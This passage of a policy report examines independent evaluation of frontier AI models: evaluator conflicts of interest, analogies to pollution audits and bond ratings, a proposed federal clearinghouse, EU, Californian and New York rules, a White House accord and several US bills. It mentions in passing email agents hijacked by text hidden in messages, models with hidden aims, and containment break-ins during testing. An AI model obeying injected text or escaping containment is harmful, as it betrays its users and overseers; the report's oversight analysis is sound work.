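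OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

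Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator, but staff may have had no clear rule about what they could tell METR. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, who will rarely know what was left out.

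Developers could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell a named evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Employees should also be able to raise concerns with the evaluator without a manager present.

Good treatment of evaluators and employees still achieves little if the company ignores what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. OpenAI set a useful precedent with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It had tested whether criminals could make the model dangerous through further training, and it asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. Their advice changed the final tests. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, so readers can judge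 its reasons.

### Pollution audits and bond ratings

No published experiment has measured how much payment by developers biases AI evaluations. The best evidence comes from other markets where the assessed company pays its assessor.

Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. The researchers chose some factories at random for a reformed system and left the rest in the usual one. Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

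In the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut pollution modestly, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are selected and paid can corrupt an audit market. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together. Random assignment might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

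Pollution also has a true value that a second engineer can measure. Some AI claims can be rechecked in a similar way. If a laboratory reports that none of 300 hostile emails hijacked an agent, another laboratory can rerun 60 of them. If the true hijack rate is 5%, the chance of seeing at least one hijack is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At a true rate of 1%, it is only 45%, so a small recheck is much more likely to catch large errors than small ones. A single hijack wouldn't prove that the first laboratory was dishonest, because an agent can respond differently to the same email. A recheck like this can't settle a claim that a model has no hidden aims.

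Credit ratings are closer to such claims because they are judgements about the future. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that two agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, gave the same bonds. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings, while Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. During that period, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

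The increase in ratings was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter most, although higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. The increase happened without issuers having to make payment depend on the rating, so OpenAI's promise not to make payment depend on the result is only limited reassurance.

Neither study shows that AI evaluators are as biased as Gujarat's auditors. METR and Apollo publish under their own names and would lose credibility if a serious failure followed a favourable report. They have also published unwelcome findings. The risk of bias is probably greater in a future mass market, where hundreds of little-known firms would compete to certify email agents and customers would rarely learn which firms had been lenient.

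### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a remedy much like the Gujarat reform. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation too, but the clearinghouse would also change who picks and pays the auditor.

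In the earlier example, a harsh report cost the laboratory an expected $240,000 in future work. If a clearinghouse assigned the work, the report wouldn't affect the laboratory's next job, so that cost would fall to zero. Pooled fees would also help new firms that have no wealthy donors or existing clients.

Garcia and Siegel Singh overstate the problem when they write that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. FAR.AI, for example, chose which models to put on its leaderboard. But outsiders who work without a company's cooperation rarely get the access they need to test the more difficult claims, so the proposal addresses a real gap.

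An opt-in scheme is weak because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the technical expertise already exists but that AI lacks a system that "requires and rewards" independent evaluation. Buyers and insurers could provide some of the reward by accepting only reports from evaluators the developer did not pick. However, if the largest developers supplied most of the fund's money, they could still threaten to withdraw it.

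Random assignment is also harder in AI than in Gujarat because few organisations can assess a frontier model for hidden misalignment. If four qualify and two have commercial ties to the developer, the draw is between the other two, and the developer can prepare for both. New evaluators also need weeks to learn a company's systems. The clearinghouse could assign an evaluator for two or three years and then replace it with another, which would keep most of that knowledge without letting the developer choose. For ordinary hijacking tests, which many laboratories can run, it could draw a new evaluator each time.

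Political control may be the most serious objection. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their experts. They therefore want private auditors to do the assessments and a federal body to oversee them. But that body would decide which auditors are accredited and which one gets each job, so a president who controlled it could favour friendly auditors or companies. CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that the concern is realistic. Congress could require a fixed lottery with public results, which would be harder to manipulate than assignment by officials.

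### Disclosing conflicts and defining independence

Disclosure is cheaper and could begin immediately. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded pilot cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Such records let a buyer see, for instance, that OpenAI approved the evaluators' staff.

A buyer who knows about a conflict of interest still has to guess how much it changed the result. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how well people do this. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. When advisers earned more for high estimates and did not disclose this, they suggested about $20 on average. When they had to disclose it, they suggested about $24. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by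 enough. The participants were students with no professional reputation to lose, so the effect may be smaller among evaluators. The result is still a good reason to remove conflicts where possible rather than only disclose them.

Disclosure also needs an agreed definition of a conflict of interest. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments of developers' safeguards. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, objects that the accord doesn't define who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work. She also warns that very expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

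She discloses that her firm sells such assessments, and strict accreditation rules would favour established firms like hers over new competitors. Her objection is still sound. She also argues that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. The same concern applies to AIUC-1, which her own firm audits, because AIUC helps applicants fix their controls.

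Even a fully independent evaluator can assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A neutral way to choose and pay the evaluator helps mainly with the last of these problems. The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

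A clearinghouse could repeat that mistake if developers still decided what to test. It might assign a good laboratory to test whether the email agent obeys text hidden in messages, but not ask it to check the calendar invitations and attachments that the agent also reads. The clearinghouse should therefore set a minimum scope for each type of product and let the evaluator extend it without the developer's permission.

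## Laws and commitments that call for outside checks

Congress has not created a clearinghouse, and most of the deeper evaluations described so far needed the developer's consent. A few laws and public commitments call for outside checks. Some require a developer to have an outsider assess its models. Others require it only to disclose whether an outsider did, so a company with no outside assessment can comply by saying so.

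### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, but doesn't require an outsider to do any of the testing. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

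The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 calls for outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the terms on outside evaluation. A provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act.

Under the Code, a signatory tests its model for systemic risks and also has qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. The signatory chooses them, and no outside body accredits them.

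A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the signatory makes the comparison itself. The second could become a loophole, because few organisations can test a frontier model for the hardest risks, and they may all turn down a company that offers poor terms. A signatory that uses either exception has to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

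The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules. They can delay publication of the results by at most 30 working days, except in unusual cases. These terms are close to the safe harbours that Longpre's group asked for, and much better for evaluators than a contract that lets the developer refuse publication.

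The AI Office receives a report on each model, with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The public gets a summary at most. An unfavourable evaluation doesn't block a release, because the signatory decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Commission can challenge that decision. Its enforcement powers over these providers began on 2 August 2026, although providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, which is probably too short a time for a contested case to reach a fine.

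### Disclosure laws in California and New York

American states acted before Congress. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then focused more on transparency and less on liability.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its approach to using third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

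SB 53 gives some security claims legal weight. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For example, a developer could face a penalty if it reported that an outside laboratory had spent six weeks trying and failing to get help with a biological weapon from the developer's model, when the laboratory had stopped after two days. A developer that hired no laboratory and reported that would comply.

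New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. It also requires disclosure of outside assessments but does not require the assessments themselves. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the act, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a "single incident". If criminals hijacked 1,000 companies' email agents and stole $2 million from each, the total loss of $2 billion would exceed the laws' $1 billion threshold, but a developer could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents. Either way, the maker of the email agent would have duties under these laws only if it also trained frontier models.

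CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on laws that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These laws have the advantage of not depending on a mature science of evaluation, because a prosecutor can compare what a company said with what it did even if nobody agrees on how safe the model is.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord calls for four layers of control:

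1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the auditors' reports.

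The third layer is a promise to have an outside check, which is more than California or New York requires. But the accord doesn't define independence, as Desai complained, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or give them to the government.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that never hired an auditor would break only its promise, though one that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might break ordinary consumer law.

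The companies have since accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the White House published them on 3 December, in a statement that lists SpaceX instead of xAI (Elon Musk runs both). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

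The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could spend that month advising on them, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design.

### Independent verification organisations

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 111 would require large frontier developers to publish a framework and disclose their use of outside assessors, much as state laws do. Section 112 would also require them to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government.

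The director of CAISI would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and audit methods, how it would check that developers had corrected problems, and how it would update its methods for new models. The director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The director would also write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. A firm that sells security filters to developers would probably struggle to get a licence.

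This would give AI the accreditation body it lacks, at least for frontier developers. The director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, relied on obsolete methods or had verified models that turned out not to be safe enough. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times what Congress gives it now.

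The first audit would be due within a year of the law's passage, with further audits every six months. The IVO would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could set narrow rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any significant limit on its access.

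The draft defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in certain ways. If a model's benefits were worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. No evaluator can measure such a chance that precisely. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could give only a rough figure for how much the company's research had sped up, which is far easier to estimate than the chance of a catastrophe.

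An IVO's adverse finding would have little direct legal effect. The developer would have to tell CAISI within 30 days what it intended to do, and attach the IVO's signed opinion on whether that was enough. A developer that broke its own framework, refused access or lied in its report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But if the IVO found that the developer had followed its framework but the framework was too weak, the developer would not have broken the law and could release the model.

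The maximum penalty of $365 million a year for one continuing violation is 73% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.7% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would allow a fine of $1.5 billion on the larger company.

If the IVO's opinion of a model changed between audits, it would have seven days to notify CAISI. This is a good way to deal with audits going out of date, because new evidence could require a report before the next scheduled audit.

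The audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information law. CAISI would publish only summaries of the combined findings, so a company choosing a model for its email agent couldn't learn which developer had done badly. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

The draft would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits if a model they had audited caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work without some protection, because one claim could bankrupt them. But the protection would also cover carelessness, so an IVO's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

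The draft's most criticized clause would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because of this clause. The block on state laws and the audit system would both expire after three years. Because the first audit would be due after one year, developers might go through only four rounds before then.

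### From the June draft to the December bills

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It makes a new under secretary in the Commerce Department responsible for licensing, instead of CAISI's director (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It also restores the states' "single incident" condition, which the June draft had dropped (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

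The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the July bill, noted that the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor.

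The three main proposals by 4 December were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

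| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | The government's approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| When the check matters most | When the government considers blocking a dangerous model | Before every release of an advanced model | Before the company uses the model internally or releases it |

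An IVO would have much more influence under MONITOR than under the June draft, since the government would have to approve each model before release. The pressure on IVOs to be lenient would also grow, because a delayed release can cost a developer far more than an audit fee.

SAFE AI would avoid this problem by using government staff. It would also test models before internal use, which suits claims about containment better because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing. But the evaluators would depend on the Commerce Department, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 show how easily an administration can restrict what such evaluators publish.

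SAFE AI would let the government demand more than the other two would. CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept releasing versions of Claude Fable at its 2026 pace, about seven more would come out in that time.

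SAFE AI was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto any of these bills.

### Whether the law should require outside checks

In a statement that Capitol Releases published when the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the July bill, Trahan argues that Congress must act "before the next major incident". A mandatory check would cover developers that would opt out of a voluntary one, and it would give the evaluator a right to records it would otherwise have to negotiate for.

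Supporters of mandatory checks disagree about who should carry them out. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants competing private verifiers to do the work. The law would set the goal, verifiers would keep improving their methods, and the government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work failed in practice. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, told Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

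Competition can improve methods, but it does little to expose bad verifiers when serious failures are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier has two clients, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The verifier would have an 89% chance of a clean record after three years (0.98⁶). A strict verifier with two clients at 0.5% risk each would have a 97% chance. Their records would probably look identical. The government would have to recheck some audits itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The June draft allowed for this by letting CAISI order extra audits to reproduce an IVO's findings.

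The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that the effectiveness of a rule requiring checks before release is limited by CAISI's capacity to carry them out. Licensing private firms to run checks would ease CAISI's staff shortage and make it harder for one administration to control every result.

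The White House favors voluntary commitments. Trump said AI companies should police themselves and promised not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This approach has been quick. The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors about three months after signing, whereas the June draft would have given them a year after it became law. But a company can leave the accord or choose a lenient auditor without penalty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start", and the accord acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense.

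Others, including Michael Kratsios, would develop standards first. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would have CAISI develop voluntary best practices and test whether existing evaluation methods work. It would not require developers to undergo an audit. The problem behind this caution, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it, is that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts disagree about the main risks. If a law required models to pass a poor test, developers would train them to pass it.

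The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is a warning against making laws wait for complete standards. If a law takes effect only when the standards are ready, companies that help write them can delay it by drafting slowly.

Congress could set different requirements for different security claims. Auditors already know how to check who can copy a model's weights, whether a company ran the tests it reported and whether a test network has an open connection to the internet, so the law could require those checks now. It could also require outside attack tests and publication of the results, but wait to set a pass mark until there is an agreed method. The June draft included most of these requirements, but it also asked IVOs to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to measure.
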